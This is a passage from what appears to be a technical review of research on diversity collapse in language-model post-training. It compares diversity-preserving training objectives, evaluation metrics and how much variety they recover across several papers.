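For tasks with an automatic checker, *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) compares methods on Qwen2.5-0.5B, using five kinds of task with five runs each. Compared with the same version of GRPO, SetPO raised the score for variety among solutions by an average of 0.066, GAPO by 0.225, and the paper's own method, Re:Max, which replays correct solutions from earlier in training, by 0.320. GAPO did best on a meal-planning task, however. SetPO added the least variety but raised pass@8 on Python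 problems from 33.8% to 83.4%. The paper notes that SetPO and GAPO can use only the answers in the current group, which is a handicap when a problem has many more solutions than the group can hold. Moussa and colleagues' experiments with replay on SQL support this explanation.

In each of these comparisons, the developers' own method performed best. This need not reflect anything improper, since developers know best how to tune what they built. But a third party's experiment is probably better evidence of how two methods rank than a comparison run by either method's developers, and only one such experiment is available here for DivPO and DARLING.

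### Counting only the good answers

Training can make a model's answers less diverse by removing bad ones, which doesn't hurt users. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li et al., 2025) therefore counts only answers that meet a quality bar. Its prompts are 108 competition problems rewritten as open-ended requests, each of which describes some input data and asks for any function that processes it. Each model wrote 32 programs per request. A program is valid if it runs on every test input without an error and returns a result, and two programs are equivalent if they return the same results on all inputs. "Effective semantic diversity" is the number of valid programs, counting equivalent ones once, divided by 32.

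Suppose a model writes 10 valid programs after SFT, 9 of them distinct, and 25 valid programs after preference training, 15 of them distinct. The share of valid programs that are distinct falls from 90% to 60%, but effective diversity rises from 28% to 47% because many more programs are valid.

Shypula and colleagues found this pattern in models built on Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. Preference-tuned models had more effective diversity than SFT models, and both had more than pretrained models. Among valid programs alone, the preference-tuned models' outputs were more repetitive than those of the SFT models. On 100 creative-writing prompts, where a language model judged both quality and similarity, preference tuning again raised the combined score but made the stories more alike.

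The result depends on the quality threshold. Running without an error is a low threshold, and a pretrained model that often fails to meet it will do badly however varied its ideas are. A second formula in the paper, which compares programs in pairs, counts a working program and a broken one as different, so crashes can raise the score. If all of a model's working programs were equivalent, it would score 52% if half of its 32 programs crashed and zero if none did.

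Still, the finding changes what a new objective has to beat, since ordinary training may already have increased usable variety. NoveltyBench's set utility measures something similar. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, GRPO lowered this utility with groups of two but raised it slightly with groups of eight, even though the model trained with groups of eight also gave fewer distinct answers than the starting model. Team-GRPO improved on both baselines. For groups of eight, however, the recovered share of utility would be −509%, because GRPO had caused no loss to recover.

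On NoveltyBench, Ismayilzada and colleagues found that their creativity-weighted models gave more novel answers than a model trained only with SFT, but the SFT model's answers scored higher for quality.

### Weak points in the evidence

The models that score the outputs are often related to the models that guided training. When Gao and colleagues used Claude as an independent judge, Team-GRPO's lead in utility was 0.61 with groups of two and 0.26 with groups of eight, about half the lead measured by the benchmark's scorer. Its lead in distinct answers grew slightly. MoDA trains on embedding distance, and on NoveltyBench it is 24% ahead of DivPO by that measure but 3% ahead by a separate classifier that detects differences in logical content.

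Quality scores also aren't comparable across papers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, before any further training, has an AlpacaEval win rate of 23.6% in the DivPO paper and 31.9% in the DARLING paper. This 8.3-point gap is larger than any difference between DARLING and GRPO.

Few of the comparisons include a well-tuned sampling temperature, which can be changed without retraining. The DARLING paper's temperature check leaves out DivPO and the unlikeliness reward. Those two methods differ by 0.81 distinct answers, about as many as Misaki and Akiba gained on another model by raising the temperature alone.

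Most of the models are also small. Samuel and colleagues used models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and one training run per method, and the 70B Llama model is the only large one in the NoveltyBench table. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) finds that, among instruction-tuned models, larger ones tell less varied stories. Asking for several stories at once removed the trend only in the Llama family. Larger models may therefore have more variety to regain, but it is hard to predict from an 8B model how much an objective would restore. Shypula and colleagues found that larger models had slightly more effective diversity, which is compatible with the finding on stories if larger models also fail less often.

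Few papers include human ratings, and where they exist, the gaps between objectives differ in size from those in automatic scores. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos found DivLM 10.5% more diverse than weighted DPO on their automatic scores and 31% more diverse according to three human raters, and they suggest that automatic measures should take quality into account. They also compare the models with human writing, which most papers don't do. Stories that people wrote for the same prompts had an average embedding distance of 0.297. The Llama starting model reached 42% of that distance and DivLM 76%. Weighted DPO reached 79%, but almost all of its stories were incomplete, so a comparison with human diversity is of little use without a check on quality.

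Some kinds of sameness don't show up in any of these scores. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* suggests that the emotional arcs of stories converge because training amplifies preferences that are only implicit in the reward. An objective that spreads out embeddings would not necessarily counteract this convergence.

The papers compared here offer no evidence from commercial products. DARLING comes from Meta's research lab, but the paper describes experiments on open models and does not report using the objective in a deployed assistant. None of the other papers includes a frontier developer's account of using such an objective.

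### What is left to recover after fine-tuning

The recovered share treats the starting model as 100%, so it does not count the diversity that SFT had already removed. In Karouzos and colleagues' measurements of Olmo 3, the Instruct line lost 66 percentage points of embedding distance, and an objective that prevented every loss after SFT would have saved 28 of them. The Think line had no net loss after SFT for a better preference objective to prevent.

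Samuel and colleagues' counts allow the same calculation with the pretrained model's variety as full recovery (100%). For LLaMA-3.1-8B, restoring the DPO model's variety to the starting model's level would recover only 29% of the loss. DivPO recovers 25% and ReDiPO 73%. The shares are more stable in this calculation because the loss is large for all three of their models. ReDiPO recovers 75% on OLMo and 55% on Qwen. Full recovery would be a poor goal, though, because the pretrained models follow instructions badly.

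To make output more diverse than the starting model's, training must push answers apart or bring in new ones. A penalty for moving away from the reference model cannot do this, because the reference model is usually the starting model. A reward can if rare answers still appear in the samples, as DARLING's result with the 70B model shows. ReDiPO and DivLM bring in outside text. Olmo 3 is another example. Its Instruct line started from the Think line after SFT, not from the pretrained model. Most of the variety was already gone by then, but a second round of SFT on data from more sources recovered a median of 40% of the loss.

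Karouzos and colleagues had the Think models answer without first writing out their reasoning. Accuracy on GSM8K fell by 18 points, and the final answers were no more varied, apart from small increases on stories and formatting tasks. The loss of diversity was in the weights, so restoring it requires changing the training or the way outputs are sampled.

How much diversity is worth recovering depends on the task. When Karouzos and colleagues looked only at correct answers, 57% to 64% of the fall in embedding distance remained on the mathematics tasks, compared with 38% on MBPP, a set of short programming problems. Most of the variety lost on MBPP had therefore been among wrong programs. On story prompts, the finished Think and Instruct models had lost 63% of the pretrained model's variety, but judges preferred their stories to the pretrained model's in over 97% of comparisons. The models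 trained with reinforcement learning alone kept nearly all of the variety but won only about half of their comparisons.

The Think line lost the most diversity on questions about values and contested topics, where embedding distance fell by 78%. A diversity objective could raise that distance without restoring the views that had disappeared. Embedding distance measures how far apart the answers are, and widely spread answers can still leave out a position that many people hold.
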